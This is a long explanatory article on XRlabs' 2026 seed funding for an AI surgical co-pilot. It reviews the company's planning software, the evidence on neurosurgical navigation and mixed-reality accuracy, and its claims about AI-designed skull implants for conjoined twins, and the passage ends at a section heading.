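# XRlabs and its $8.4 million seed round for an AI surgical co-pilot

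## What XRlabs announced, and the operating-room technology behind it

On 19 October 2026, XRlabs, a London company that makes software for surgeons, announced that it had raised $8.4 million in a seed round, an early sale of shares usually made before a company has much revenue. According to Bipsiq's *XRlabs Raises $8.4 Million in Seed Funding Led by Playground Global* (2026), the investment firm Playground Global led the round, Eka Ventures took part, and the money will pay for product development, regulatory work and further clinical evaluation. In its own release, XRlabs (2026) called the product it is building an "AI-powered surgical co-pilot". Such software interprets what is happening during an operation and assists the surgeon, who stays in control.

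Ali Haddad, a practising neurosurgeon, founded XRlabs in 2024. Its first product, XRlabs SIM, turns a patient's scans into a 3D model on which a surgical team can plan and rehearse an operation. Surgeons already use it. In the TIME article *XRlabs SIM*, Mullich (2025) reported users in the UK, the US and Turkey. SurgicalOS, the co-pilot, would combine live surgical video, navigation data and scans in a single view during the operation. It is still in development, and hospitals cannot buy it.

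### What a neurosurgeon sees

Before a brain operation, the hospital scans the patient's head. Computed tomography (CT) uses X-rays to build cross-sections of the head and shows bone well. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) uses a strong magnetic field and radio waves. It distinguishes soft tissues much better than CT, so surgeons rely on it for tumours. But MRI can distort the shape of what it shows, which makes it harder to overlay on an undistorted CT scan, as *Intraoperative Computed Tomography, Ultrasound, and Augmented Reality in Mesial Temporal Lobe Epilepsy* explains.

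Once the skull is open, the surgeon works under magnification. Yangi, Gok and colleagues (2026), in *Current State of the Art in Neurosurgical Operative Microscopes*, date the microscope's first use in neurosurgery to 1957, when Theodore Kurze used one to remove a tumour from the facial nerve of a five-year-old. The surgeon looks through eyepieces at a brightly lit, enlarged view. The bulky optics have to sit directly over the wound, so surgeons must constantly compromise between adjusting the microscope and adjusting their own posture, according to *Exoscope versus microscope in spine surgery*.

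An exoscope replaces the eyepieces with a camera that hangs above the patient and sends a magnified picture, often in 3D, to a large screen that the surgeon watches while operating. Surgeons can hold their heads up, and everybody in the room can follow the same picture. XRlabs has tried its software on the ORBEYE, an exoscope made by Japan's Olympus. The ORBEYE magnifies up to 26 times (13 times through zoom, doubled on the monitor) and works from 22 to 55 centimetres above the tissue.

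Yangi and colleagues list drawbacks of exoscopes, including weaker depth perception, image problems in deep cavities and a higher price. The ORBEYE's view can also appear rotated to an assistant standing elsewhere at the table. The review is inconsistent on training, calling the learning curve short for exoscopes in general but steep for the ORBEYE. Much of the review's technical data comes from the manufacturers. *Exoscope-assisted spine surgery* adds that most comparisons with microscopes are retrospective series, feasibility reports or surgeons' own impressions. Better posture is the most consistent finding, while the evidence for less bleeding or shorter operations is weaker.

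Exoscopes appeal to software companies because the surgeon's whole view is already a digital video signal, which a computer can analyse without any change to the optics. Many newer microscopes also have cameras, so the same approach could in principle work with them.

Microscopes and exoscopes show only the exposed surface. To locate what lies beneath it, surgeons use neuronavigation, which Sulangi, Husain and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronavigation in glioma resection*, liken to GPS. It has become standard for tumour surgery inside the skull, according to *Automatic Image Registration Provides Superior Accuracy Compared with Surface Matching*. Staff fix the patient's head in a holder and attach a small frame carrying reflective spheres. Infrared cameras track those spheres and similar ones on the instruments, so a computer can calculate where each instrument is relative to the head.

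The computer must still align the scan or 3D model with the patient's actual position, a step called registration. In the operations recorded in *ReMIND*, a database of brain-surgery images, the team touched a tracked pointer to the root of the nose and the outer corner of each eye. They then collected a dense set of points across the skin, which the software used to refine the match with the skin surface in the MRI. After that, a monitor could show an instrument's position on the scan.

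Navigation can be wrong by several millimetres, which is a lot near an artery or an optic nerve. *Intraoperative Computed Tomography, Ultrasound, and Augmented Reality in Mesial Temporal Lobe Epilepsy* reports errors at the target of 1.8 to 5.0 mm for registration with markers or anatomical landmarks. The brain also moves during surgery. Fluid escapes when the surgeon opens the dura, the membrane around the brain, and the remaining brain shifts as tissue comes out. *Supramaximal Resection in Glioblastoma* gives an average displacement of 4.6 mm at the surface after the dura is opened and 5.1 mm at the deep edge of the tumour. In one series the surface moved by as much as 24 mm.

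Surgeons still find navigation useful. In a multicentre cohort cited by the same review, they achieved gross total resection, the removal of the entire targeted tumour, in 56% of patients with navigation and 35.5% without it, although a cohort study cannot rule out other differences between the two groups. Surgeons can also update the map during the operation with a new CT, MRI or ultrasound scan. But however good its AI is, any co-pilot that relies on the scan made before surgery is subject to both the registration error and the error caused by the brain's movement.

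### Why the information sits on separate screens

A surgeon may therefore have the live view in the eyepieces or on one monitor, and the navigation display on a separate monitor. *Augmented reality for endoscopic transsphenoidal surgery* (Higa, Nkatha and colleagues, 2024) describes the drawbacks of this in operations that reach the pituitary gland through the nose. The surgeon stops operating, places a probe on the spot in question, possibly beside a delicate structure, and looks away from the wound to the navigation monitor. The monitor usually shows the scan as flat slices in three planes, which the surgeon has to combine mentally into a three-dimensional picture of the anatomy.

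Much of the separation has commercial origins. For decades, manufacturers connected their devices through proprietary protocols, often worked out between two companies at a time, according to *Threat Assessment and Risk Analysis (TARA) for Interoperable Medical Devices*. The open ISO/IEEE 11073 SDC standards now give equipment from different makers a shared vocabulary and way to communicate. But *Simulation-based detection of usability conflicts for an ISO/IEEE 11073 SDC workstation* warns that moving the functions of several devices to one workstation with shared controls can create new conflicts.

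XRlabs wants to solve this problem. In a January 2026 release, XRlabs (2026) quoted Haddad as saying of the video and instrument data that surgery generates that "very little of it becomes real-time intelligence at the point of care." That is a sales argument, but people outside the company make a similar complaint. *Surgery 4.0* argues that a fully connected operating room captures, transmits and displays data but gives surgeons no lessons from previous procedures. XRlabs proposes SurgicalOS as software that hospitals could add to the scopes they already own.

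### Four kinds of help

A surgical "co-pilot" may display information, recognise instruments or anatomy, control equipment, or advise on the next step. Success at one of these jobs is weak evidence of success at another.

Display is the most familiar of these, and it does not require AI during the operation. *Augmented Reality in Extratemporal Lobe Epilepsy Surgery* describes procedures in which a Zeiss microscope superimposed outlines of lesions, blood vessels and other structures on the surgeon's view. In the operation described in *Minimal invasive vertical hemispherotomy in a 2.5-month-old infant with hemispheric Sturge-Weber Syndrome*, the microscope's eyepiece also showed the position of the suction tip on three MRI slices, so the surgeon could check the scan without looking up. Separate screens are common, but some hospitals have already reduced the need for them by using microscopes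 and navigation systems built to work together.

Surgeons can also use extended reality (XR), a general term for headset displays that replace the user's view or add virtual objects to it. When the objects appear in the user's real surroundings, the usual term is mixed reality. Pitt Neurosurgery's *Surreality Lab Advances Mixed-Reality Surgery From the Lab to the OR* (2026) describes how two surgeons in Pittsburgh removed a pituitary tumour using software for Apple Vision Pro goggles that lets the wearer view CT scans in mid-air and adjust them by hand without breaking sterility.

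Adding information to a surgeon's view does not always help. Higa and colleagues tested mock overlays with neurosurgeons, who wanted to see only the critical structures and did not want solid shapes hiding the real anatomy. The four surgeons who ranked the designs each chose a different favourite. All seven participants across the two studies came from one hospital, so the results are design suggestions more than general findings. The researchers deferred the problem of inattentional blindness, in which a person concentrating on one thing misses another in plain sight.

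Recognition is harder because the software has to work out what an image contains. The basic operation is segmentation, which means marking which parts of a scan or video frame belong to which structure or instrument. *Deep learning in neurosurgery* describes NeuroIGN, a research navigation system that uses a trained model to mark brain tumours on MRI. NeuroIGN's developers reported good accuracy. On live video, the equivalent would be marking the pixels that belong to a pair of forceps and updating the marking as the forceps move.

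Each of those passes is inference, which means running a trained AI model on new data. The results have to arrive quickly, because a label that lags behind a moving instrument is useless or even harmful. XRlabs therefore uses edge computing, which means processing data on a computer in the room instead of in a remote data centre. In its tests, a Jetson Thor, a compact computer from the chipmaker Nvidia, analyses the exoscope's video.

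In a March 2026 release, XRlabs (2026) listed recognising both instruments and "key anatomical regions" among the functions it is working on, but gave no accuracy figures for either. Anatomy is probably a good deal harder to recognise. A steel instrument looks much the same from one patient to the next, but a tumour may not, and surgeons use fluorescent dyes partly to help them tell tumour from healthy brain. A system that tracks instruments reliably may therefore still be unable to find the edge of a tumour.

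Recognition can also be used to control equipment. Zeiss's Kinevo 900 S microscope, launched in 2024, has a function called AutoCenter. An AI-trained algorithm finds the tips of the surgeon's instruments and the microscope centres its view on them, which spares the surgeon repeated manual adjustments in small, deep openings. XRlabs is pursuing something similar for exoscopes, with the surgeon's gaze and voice as additional controls. The distinctive part of its proposal is adding automatic centring to other manufacturers' equipment.

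How much time or effort this automation would save is uncertain, because frequent camera adjustments may not be a burden. *Comparing the ergonomic aspects of the exoscope and microscope in neurosurgery* found that surgeons adjusted an exoscope's camera 32% more often than a microscope's eyepieces, but reported less fatigue with the exoscope. The study suggests that they may have adjusted the camera more often because it moves more freely.

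Advice on the next step is the most ambitious and least developed kind of help. *Service-oriented Device Connectivity interface for a situation recognition system in the OR* describes one of the closer examples, a research system called the OR-Pad. Before the operation, the surgeon selects information to appear at particular stages. A separate system is supposed to recognise the current stage and estimate the time remaining, so that the information appears without anyone asking for it. The OR-Pad does not recommend what to do, because the surgeon has chosen the content in advance. XRlabs mentions "emerging guidance" in its March release, but also cautions that references to future features describe goals and carry no commitment on performance or availability.

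If the camera drifts to the wrong place, the surgeon sees it immediately and can move it back. Poor advice about where to cut might look reasonable until after the surgeon has followed it, so a company would need much stronger evidence before offering this kind of guidance.

In the system that XRlabs describes, the AI's physical action is limited to the camera's framing and focus. The surgeon holds the instruments and decides what to do with them. XRlabs uses Nvidia's term "physical AI", meaning AI that perceives and acts in the physical world, though the phrase can easily suggest a machine holding a scalpel. The system differs from the robots long used in neurosurgery, where Yik San Kwoh carried out the earliest known robot-assisted procedure in 1985 with a robot guided by CT.

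## 2024 to 2025: software for planning operations in three dimensions

XRlabs, then called XARlabs, began with simXAR, software that surgeons use before an operation. Haddad developed it independently while he was in the NHS Clinical Entrepreneur Programme, which helps health-service staff start companies. In King's College London's *XARLabs is revolutionising surgery with mixed reality at LIHE* (2024), he recalled being "a team of one", working more or less out of his garage. He had already co-founded GoodSAM, an app that calls first responders to emergencies, according to London Tech Week's *Ali Haddad*. By December 2024 XARlabs had moved into a medical-technology hub at King's and hired a recent graduate as a biomedical engineer, and its team photograph showed five people.

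### The first hospital and the first twins

Haddad joined Imperial College Healthcare NHS Trust in London as a neurosurgery registrar, a doctor training to be a specialist, and his colleagues there adopted simXAR. The trust's *NHS neurosurgeons introducing cutting-edge, mixed reality technology to improve care* explains that the department first planned to use it for training, with money from NHS England. The surgeons then began using it in some consultations and to prepare for certain brain and spine operations. A surgeon and a trainee or patient wear Magic Leap 2 headsets to view a 3D model of the patient's anatomy, which the surgeon can enlarge, rotate or step inside.

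The team made its first highly detailed model from the scans of a man who had come to Charing Cross Hospital in 2023 with two aneurysms, weak spots where an artery balloons outwards. He had already recovered, and the model was used in training sessions. A later patient, Jacqueline, saw a model of her own aneurysm before surgeons treated it. The trust reported that the model made the aneurysm easier to understand and that she consented with greater confidence. But the surgeons based their decisions and her treatment plan on the imaging and software they already had.

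Imperial used simXAR mainly to teach, explain and prepare for surgery. Staff there said they were starting to see benefits, but the trust published no measurements. It was also not independent, because Haddad worked in the department that adopted his software. He hoped to begin clinical trials of its use during surgery within a couple of years.

On 21 February 2025, surgeons in London and in Hershey, Pennsylvania, used headsets to view the same models and compare possible surgical strategies. Imperial College Healthcare NHS Trust's *UK and US neurosurgeons in mixed reality first* describes a tumour that extended from the eye socket to the brain. Penn State also mentions a malformed blood vessel at the base of the skull, so each hospital contributed a case. The trust believed this remote case conference was the first of its kind to be publicly documented.

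The best-known early use of simXAR was in Turkey, in the separation of Minal and Mirha, twin girls from Pakistan who were joined at the head (craniopagus) and shared vital blood vessels. Noor ul Owase Jeelani, a neurosurgeon at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London and founder of the charity Gemini Untwined, led the surgery at Ankara Bilkent City Hospital. The team worked in two stages, and the last procedure took 14 hours. The New Times' *Rare conjoined twin girls separated after 14 hour operation using mixed reality* dates the operation to 19 July 2024.

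According to Gemini Untwined's *Mirha and Minal* (2024), the teams in Turkey and the UK used Haddad's platform to build a detailed model of the twins' anatomy, and the surgeons rehearsed on it. The girls made a full recovery. Jeelani's charity credits the rehearsal with improving precision and safety, but gives no measure of either. This was the charity's eighth successful separation. King's College London describes it as simXAR's first use in such a complex procedure, so the previous seven were done without the software.

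XARlabs became XRlabs in 2025, and simXAR became XRlabs SIM. London Tech Week still listed Haddad under the old company name in June. The company was using the new name by 9 October, when XRlabs (2025) announced that TIME had chosen XRlabs SIM for its Best Inventions list. Mullich, who wrote the magazine's entry, highlighted the separation of the Pakistani twins. The list was TIME's longest so far, with 300 inventions and 100 special mentions, according to InPublishing's *TIME reveals best inventions of 2025* (2025). Inclusion shows that the magazine's editors found the product interesting, but a hospital considering the product would also want to know how accurate its models are and whether using them improves operations.

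### From scan slices to a model in a headset

A CT or MRI scan is a stack of slices, each a grid of grey values. Together the slices form a block of small boxes called voxels, and the brightness of each voxel depends on the tissue inside it. Software or a person then segments the block by marking which voxels belong to each structure. Bone is much brighter than its surroundings on CT, so a simple brightness threshold picks out most of the skull. A thin vein or the edge of a tumour is harder to segment because it may barely differ in brightness from the tissue next to it.

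Mullich writes that XRlabs SIM uses AI to convert the scans. People probably did some of this work at first, since the engineer XARlabs hired in 2024 told King's that he was helping with "3D segmentations". Manual segmentation is still common when accuracy is the priority. For the experiment in *Comparing augmented reality-assisted and freehand external ventricular drain placement* (2025), van Doormaal, Colombo and colleagues marked the skin, skull, brain and fluid-filled ventricles by hand, although the platform they were testing can segment scans automatically.

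The software must then turn the marked voxels into something a headset can draw. Surface rendering wraps each structure in a mesh of small triangles. Volume rendering instead gives every voxel a colour and a degree of transparency, then calculates the colour seen along each line of sight through the block, which takes far more computing. *SurgNavAR* (Thabit, Benmahdjoub and colleagues, 2026), a free navigation system for headsets, uses surface meshes because headsets have limited computing power. Meshes also let the surgeon hide the skull, fade one structure or recolour another.

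A mesh puts a sharp boundary around a structure even where the scan is ambiguous, so a tumour that merges gradually into healthy brain can look as if it has a definite edge. XARlabs said that simXAR renders on the headset itself, but did not specify the rendering method.

Finally, the headset draws a slightly different picture for each eye and uses its cameras and motion sensors to keep the model in place while the wearer walks around it. Planning requires no further step, because the model can float in the middle of a meeting room and nobody needs to know where the patient is. The model itself can still be wrong, for example if the segmentation has left out a blood vessel.

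### Lining the model up with the patient

Some surgeons would also like to see the model on the patient, as if looking through the skin. That requires registration, and XARlabs made its boldest technical claims about it. In February 2025, when it announced $2.3 million of investment, XARlabs (2025) promised "unparalleled precision" from markerless tracking but gave no error in millimetres. It also called simXAR the only mixed-reality tool in healthcare that combined markerless tracking with rendering on the headset.

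It is unclear how far simXAR could superimpose models onto patients in practice. The King's College London article says in one passage that XARlabs is still working on this, and in another that the software can already do it. The first description fits better with Imperial's plans, since the trust wanted to assess surgical guidance as a possible use once it had ethical and regulatory approval.

The simplest kind of registration matches a few landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes, between the scan and the patient. Call the positions in the scan $p_1, \dots, p_N$ and the matching positions on the patient $q_1, \dots, q_N$. The software looks for the rotation $R$ and the shift $t$ that bring the two sets as close together as possible:

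$$\min_{R,\,t}\;\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left\lVert q_i-(R\,p_i+t)\right\rVert^2$$

This least-squares fit is called rigid because the model can turn and slide but not stretch or bend. Thabit and colleagues solve it with singular value decomposition, a standard way of factorising a matrix, which gives the best rotation directly. The best shift is then $t=\bar q-R\,\bar p$, where $\bar p$ and $\bar q$ are the average positions of the two sets of points.

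Surface matching uses many more points, and their counterparts on the model don't have to be known in advance. In *Real-time augmented reality navigation in brain glioma resection*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a tracked probe over the forehead, the rims of the eye sockets and the bridge of the nose to collect 150 to 200 points. Their software used the iterative closest point algorithm, which pairs each collected point with the nearest point on the model's skin, moves the model to the least-squares fit for those pairs, and repeats until the fit stops improving. A poor starting position can trap the algorithm in a wrong alignment, because the nearest point may be on the wrong part of the face.

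Markerless registration usually captures the patient's surface with the headset's depth camera, which measures the distance to whatever is in front of it, so nobody has to attach markers or trace the skin with a probe. The method in *Markerless Augmented Reality Registration for Surgical Guidance* (2025) first corrects the depth camera's known bias. A person then puts the model roughly in place, and the software aligns it coarsely, then finely.

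Registration sets the model's position once, and tracking must then keep it aligned as people move. Thabit and colleagues write that most markerless methods can find the patient at the start but require too much computing to track the patient in real time. Surgical drapes and blood also change the surface the camera captures. One earlier team used markerless registration for placing brain drains but went back to markers for later updates. When a marker goes out of view, SurgNavAR uses the headset's map of the room to keep the model at its last known position, which works only if the patient has not moved.

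There are two common ways to state the error. The fiducial registration error is the root-mean-square distance left over at the landmarks used for the fit. Surgeons care more about the target registration error, which is the distance between where the system places a point that played no part in the fit, such as a spot inside a tumour, and where that point really is. If the target is at $x$ in the scan and at $y$ in the patient, then

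$$\mathrm{TRE}=\left\lVert (R\,x+t)-y\right\rVert$$

An alignment can fit its landmarks more closely than another and still be less accurate elsewhere. In one of Thabit and colleagues' tests on a plastic head, with a HoloLens 2 headset and a large marker, the fiducial error was 1.4 mm with six landmarks and 2.2 mm with ten. But when the researchers compared both alignments with a precise reference tracker at all ten points, the six-landmark alignment had the larger error, 2.8 mm against 2.1 mm.

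An error in the rotation moves deep targets further because they lie further from the pivot. The formula for the shift makes the average positions of the landmarks coincide, so the model pivots about that average point, which is somewhere near the face if the landmarks are facial. A target at distance $d$ from the pivot moves by $2d\sin(\theta/2)$ when the rotation is wrong by an angle $\theta$. For 1° and 100 mm, that is $2\times100\times\sin(0.5°)$, or about 1.7 mm. A target 50 mm from the pivot moves half as far. Towards the back of the head, an error too small to notice on the skin can be large enough to matter beside an artery.

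### How accurate mixed reality is in neurosurgery

XRlabs does not appear to have published any such figures for its software. A search for simXAR in PubMed, the main index of medical research, found no studies, although one could exist elsewhere or under another name. Research on other headset systems is the best available guide, but those systems may perform better or worse than XRlabs's.

*Augmented Reality in Navigated Surgery* (Nicolai, Tabernée Heijtmeijer and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 61 studies in which surgeons used headset navigation on patients between 2018 and mid-2025. Twelve of the studies were in neurosurgery, with 107 patients in the headset groups. Across all specialties, the 27 studies that reported positional error had a weighted mean of 2.58 mm, with a range of 0.8 to 13.0 mm. That average is about as good as ordinary navigation, but the reviewers warned against treating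 it as robust. Only two of the 61 studies were randomised trials, and the reviewers rated 51 as very low certainty, mainly because of small samples and weak designs.

The neurosurgical studies that set an accuracy target chose limits between 2 and 5 mm, and all of them met their own limits. Whether that is accurate enough depends on the operation. An error of 5 mm might be tolerable when a surgeon is choosing where to open the skull above a large tumour near the surface. In a keyhole operation, even a small deviation in the opening can change the path to the target, as *Accuracy of Video Optical See-Through Augmented Reality Surgical System (VOSTARS)* points out.

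In a study by Zhang and colleagues, one surgeon in Beijing used a HoloLens 2 headset for guidance while removing high-grade gliomas, a fast-growing kind of brain tumour, from six patients between April 2024 and May 2025. Registration took 4.7 minutes on average. The researchers touched three anatomical landmarks with a probe tracked by a conventional navigation system and found a mean target error of 2.1 mm.

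The surgeon wore the headset to open the skull and locate the tumour, then took it off to work under the microscope, putting it back on briefly when he needed guidance. In two patients the brain visibly shifted, the overlay no longer matched the deep structures, and he relied on ultrasound. The 2.1 mm figure is therefore weak evidence of accuracy deep in the brain late in an operation. He completely removed the contrast-enhancing part of the tumour in all six patients, but there was no comparison group, and the operating surgeon also assessed the scans afterwards.

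Older results were less encouraging. *Targeting accuracy of neuronavigation* gives average errors above 4 mm for previous HoloLens studies of head surgery, while Zhang and colleagues cite errors of 1.9 to 2.7 mm for other neurosurgical work with the same kind of headset. Some of the studies measure the distance between a virtual point and a real one, while others measure how far the user's instrument ends up from the target, which adds the user's own error.

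Laboratory models let researchers separate those errors. Thabit and colleagues tested the HoloLens 2 and the Magic Leap 2, the headset that Imperial uses for simXAR, on a 3D-printed head. Mean registration errors were roughly 2 to 4.5 mm, depending on the markers, the headset and the number of landmarks. Sixteen volunteers then tried two ways of lining up the virtual head. Matching landmarks gave an average error of 2.8 mm. Moving the model into place by eye took about twice as long and gave an average error of 6.7 mm (4.6 mm with the Magic Leap 2 and 8.9 mm with the HoloLens 2). When volunteers pushed a pointer through gelatine towards the ventricles, they strayed from the displayed path by 1 to 1.5 mm. Adding the registration, calibration and tracking errors brought the total to 2 to 3 mm.

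Results for markerless registration, the technique that XARlabs advertised, are mixed. In *All-in-One Augmented Reality Guided Head and Neck Tumor Resection* (2026), six participants each located 19 points on a silicone head and neck. The median error was 1.8 mm without markers and 1.7 mm with them. The difference was not statistically significant, but a test with only six people could easily have missed a real one. Errors were larger in live operations. *Markerless Augmented Reality Registration for Surgical Guidance* reports a median error of 3.9 mm in seven trials on patients' feet, ears and lower legs at the start of reconstructive surgery. None of the trials involved the brain. Markerless registration saves the surgical team the work of placing markers, but these studies give no reason to expect it to be more precise than registration with markers.

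The largest recent experiment tested whether the overlay helps people place a ventricular drain accurately. A surgeon pushes this tube into the brain's fluid-filled ventricles to relieve pressure, usually judging the angle from landmarks on the head. Van Doormaal and colleagues had fifteen residents and one neurosurgeon place 236 drains in realistic head models, half with a HoloLens 2 overlay and half freehand. Each person used both methods, in random order. The researchers deliberately chose difficult anatomy, with small or displaced ventricles.

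With the overlay, the median distance from drain tip to target fell from 11.4 to 7.2 mm. The share of drains in the best position rose from 37.3% to 57.6%, and the share that missed the ventricles fell from 40.7% to 21.2%. The median time, including registration, rose from a little over one minute to seven and a half minutes, a delay that matters in an emergency. The study compared the headset only with unaided judgement, so it doesn't show whether a headset does better than a conventional navigation system. Van Doormaal and colleagues note that such systems already keep poor placements below 10%, though they are expensive and slow to set up.

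All this evidence is about guidance, which was never simXAR's main documented use. A useful experiment for planning would be to show surgeons the same scans on a flat screen and in a headset, and see whether the headset leads them to choose a different operation or make fewer mistakes. XRlabs has not published a test like that either.

### Skull implants for Mercy and Goodness

In June 2026 XRlabs announced a more ambitious use of its software in a 2025 operation. Mercy and Goodness, twin girls from Ekiti State in Nigeria, had fused skulls and shared brain tissue and blood vessels. Jeelani led their separation at Sheikh Khalifa Medical City in Abu Dhabi. Gemini Untwined's *Mercy and Goodness* reports that the separation took a series of procedures over four months, the last lasting 12 hours, and involved more than 60 health professionals across four countries. The girls, who were 19 months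 old, have made a full recovery.

Separating craniopagus twins, who are joined at the head, leaves each child with a gap in the skull. A custom implant can fill the gap, but someone has to design its shape. When the damage is on one side of the head, the designer can mirror the healthy side. That does not work if the gap crosses the midline or the other side is also misshapen, and both can happen in these twins.

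A statistical shape model offers another way. Its makers collect scans of many normal skulls and mark the same set of points on each one, so that point 500, say, is always at the same place on the forehead. Each skull then becomes a long list of coordinates, $\mathbf{x}$. Averaging the lists gives a mean skull, $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$. A technique called principal component analysis finds the main ways in which real skulls depart from that mean, known as modes of variation. One mode might make the head longer and narrower, another might raise the crown. The model describes any skull as the mean plus a weighted sum of these modes:

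$$\mathbf{x}\approx\bar{\mathbf{x}}+\sum_{k=1}^{K} b_k\,\boldsymbol{\phi}_k$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\phi}_k$ is a mode and $b_k$ is its weight in a particular skull. To fill a gap, the software adjusts the weights until the model matches the remaining part of the patient's skull. It usually penalizes extreme weights so that a few odd points do not produce an implausible shape. The fitted weights also determine the missing points, which form the outer surface of the implant.

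Suppose a model has a single mode, and each unit of it makes the head 4 mm longer and the crown 1 mm higher. If the intact part of a child's skull is 8 mm longer than average, the best weight is 2, and the model predicts a crown 2 mm higher than average. The designer can therefore estimate the height of the missing bone from the intact bone. Once the model exists, fitting it takes very little computing, so a design time of seconds is plausible.

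The weak point is the training set, which consists of ordinary infant skulls. The model therefore produces a normal curve, which is presumably what the surgeons wanted, but the surviving bone of a conjoined twin may have an abnormal shape. A normally curved patch could then leave a step where it meets that bone.

XRlabs says that training its AI model on the head shapes of infants of a similar age ensured a normal curvature for each implant and removed the need for manual design. A statistical shape model or a neural network trained to complete partial skulls would fit that description. XRlabs does not disclose in the announcement which method it used, how many heads the training data contained, how it checked the results, what the implants were made of, or who manufactured them.

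Over the previous year, the company had changed how it described its implant design. Haddad's biography for London Tech Week in June 2025 credited him with the first "automated" design of a prosthesis in mixed reality. In October XRlabs wrote that its proprietary algorithms designed implants instantly. By June 2026 it was calling the implants "AI-designed" and a world first. All three descriptions could refer to the same software, since people disagree about whether fitting a statistical shape model counts as AI.

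The charity Gemini Untwined agrees that its team designed implants with mixed reality for the first time, by overlaying CT data on 3D models so that surgeons could plan the reconstruction, but its account does not mention AI. It gives at least as much attention to surgical technique. Surgeons used an "Open Book" approach, in which gravity supports the brain in place of the usual retractors, to reduce pressure on the tissue. They also began stretching the skin earlier and more gradually, which removed the need for skin grafts. The charity attributes the result to nearly two decades of experience.

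These accounts don't contradict each other, but only XRlabs claims that AI designed the implants. The company also overstates its role when it writes that its platform "enabled" the separation. The surgeons used the implants to rebuild the skulls. They also rehearsed the separation on the platform, but they had 3D imaging, augmented overlays and ultrasound as well, and their team had already completed eight successful separations.

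XRlabs's announcement wrongly described the operation as the first successful craniopagus separation completed in the Middle East. In September 2021, surgeons at Soroka University Medical Center in Beersheba, Israel, separated one-year-old twin girls in an operation that also took 12 hours (Picheta and Tal, 2021, *Conjoined twins joined at the head are separated after 12-hour surgery*). Both girls were alert and neurologically intact afterwards and started physical therapy about a week later, according to *Conjoined Twins Separated with Help of Stratasys 3D Printed Models and VR*.

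XRlabs' partners could easily have corrected this, because Jeelani also led that operation and his charity, Gemini Untwined, describes it in *Israeli Twins*. The charity claims only that the Abu Dhabi separation was the first of its kind in the United Arab Emirates. The 2024 Ankara operation, which used Haddad's own software, is another counterexample if Turkey counts as part of the Middle East. Rehearsing with such tools was not new either, since the Soroka surgeons had used 3D-printed models and virtual reality three years before simXAR's first pair of twins.

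The Abu Dhabi case shows that a team could design implants in this way and use them in an operation on two children. It is not evidence that the implants were better than a designer's would have been, because nobody reported a comparison and the girls' recovery depended on many other things, some of them also new. Stronger evidence would include how closely each implant fitted the edge of the bone, whether the surgeons had to trim it, and how it compared with a conventional design for the same skull. The shape also needs checking again after several years, because a toddler's head keeps growing.

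### More than one hundred cases

In the same announcement, XRlabs said surgeons had used its platform in "over one hundred surgical cases on three continents". The claim of three continents is plausible, because the users Mullich reported in the UK, the US and Turkey and the hospital in Abu Dhabi would cover Europe, North America and Asia.

What counts as a case is less clear. Surgeons at Imperial have used the software to train juniors, to explain an aneurysm to a patient and to prepare for operations. Any of these might count, as might the transatlantic discussion. By June 2026 the total could also have included early uses of SurgicalOS. XRlabs does not break the number down by hospital, type of operation or kind of use, or say how many patients received an implant its software designed.

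It gives no outcomes for the group either. The number suggests surgeons have found the software worth trying well beyond the two famous pairs of twins. Assessing its safety would require knowing how many operations went ahead with its help, how many of those patients had complications, and how similar patients fared without it.

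## Early 2026: AI on live surgical video, first used in a patient

XRlabs SIM works on scans made before surgery, when a delay of a few seconds does no harm. On 5 January 2026 the company announced that it was working on the harder problem of live surgical video. It described SurgicalOS as a "retrofit" layer that equipment makers and hospitals could add to existing scopes. The system would start with exoscopes and adjust the view to suit the surgeon's task, a feature XRlabs calls "context-responsive framing". The company said it had already begun early clinical evaluation, including "initial use in neurosurgery". Ten weeks later it announced that two surgeons in New York had operated with the system.

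### The computer and the software underneath

XRlabs builds on three Nvidia products. Jetson Thor is the computer in the operating room, Holoscan is the software that moves video through it, and Isaac for Healthcare is a set of tools for training and testing AI in simulation.

Jetson Thor went on general sale in August 2025. *Introducing NVIDIA Jetson Thor, the Ultimate Platform for Physical AI* (Maheshwari, 2025) presents it mainly as a computer for humanoid robots. The developer kit measures about 24 by 11 by 6 cm, has 128 GB of memory and draws between 40 and 130 watts, so it could sit on a trolley beside the exoscope. Nvidia advertises a peak of 2,070 teraflops, or 2,070 trillion calculations a second, but that is for very coarse 4-bit numbers and a network that lets the chip skip many of the calculations. Without skipping, the peak is 1,035 teraflops, or 517 with 8-bit numbers. Even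 517 teraflops is a lot for finding instruments in a video, so the quality of SurgicalOS's models is more likely to limit it than the speed of the chip.

A Holoscan program is a chain of "operators" that each do one job and pass the result to the next. One operator might receive video, another convert its colours and a third run an AI model. Developers can also divide Jetson Thor's graphics processor (GPU) into isolated parts, so that a slow AI task cannot take capacity from the live picture. That would be a sensible precaution in surgery, but XRlabs has not said whether it divides the GPU this way.

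Isaac for Healthcare follows Nvidia's "three-computer" framework. A developer trains models on the first computer, builds virtual operations on the second and runs the finished software on the third, which for XRlabs is the Jetson Thor. The March announcement of the New York operation described the company's plans in the same terms.

### Training on operations that never happened

Training a network to find forceps in video normally requires someone to mark the forceps by hand in thousands of frames. Surgical video is also hard to obtain and rarely shows the most important events, such as sudden bleeding. Simulation avoids both problems. The computer generates the scene, so it can label every pixel correctly without extra work, and developers can simulate as much bleeding as the training requires.

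Nvidia's introduction to Isaac for Healthcare explains how to make a virtual patient. One AI model, MAISI, generates an artificial CT scan, and another segments the organs in it. Software then turns the organs into meshes, much as planning software does with a real scan, and adds realistic textures. The developer adds instruments and virtual cameras, including stereo ones. Another tool, Cosmos, can produce variations on the finished scene, according to Nvidia's later guide to the platform. Before trying the trained model on a patient, the developer can do hardware-in-the-loop testing, which means feeding simulated video to the actual computer to check that it keeps up.

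A network trained only on rendered images can come to rely on quirks of the rendering and then fail on real tissue. In real surgery, steel glares under the light, blood clouds the field, and a gloved finger may cover half the instrument. The usual remedies are to randomly vary the lighting, colours and textures during training, add some hand-labelled real frames, and test the result on video from patients whose operations were not used in training.

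XRlabs has said that it takes a "simulation-first" approach and uses Isaac to bridge this gap. It has not published how much real video it trained on, which hospitals supplied it, or how accuracy on real video compares with accuracy in simulation. Nvidia's success stories are not a substitute for that information. Nvidia's best example is a research robot that lifted tissue, handled a needle and sutured a wound on its own, but moving a robot arm is a different skill from recognising instruments through an exoscope. Another example, automated needle transfer by the company Virtual Incision, was still pre-clinical.

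### One video frame, from the camera to the surgeon's eyes

XRlabs has described in some detail how it gets video in and out of the Jetson, but has said much less about what the AI does in between. The account below of tracking, voice and gaze therefore relies on standard engineering practice.

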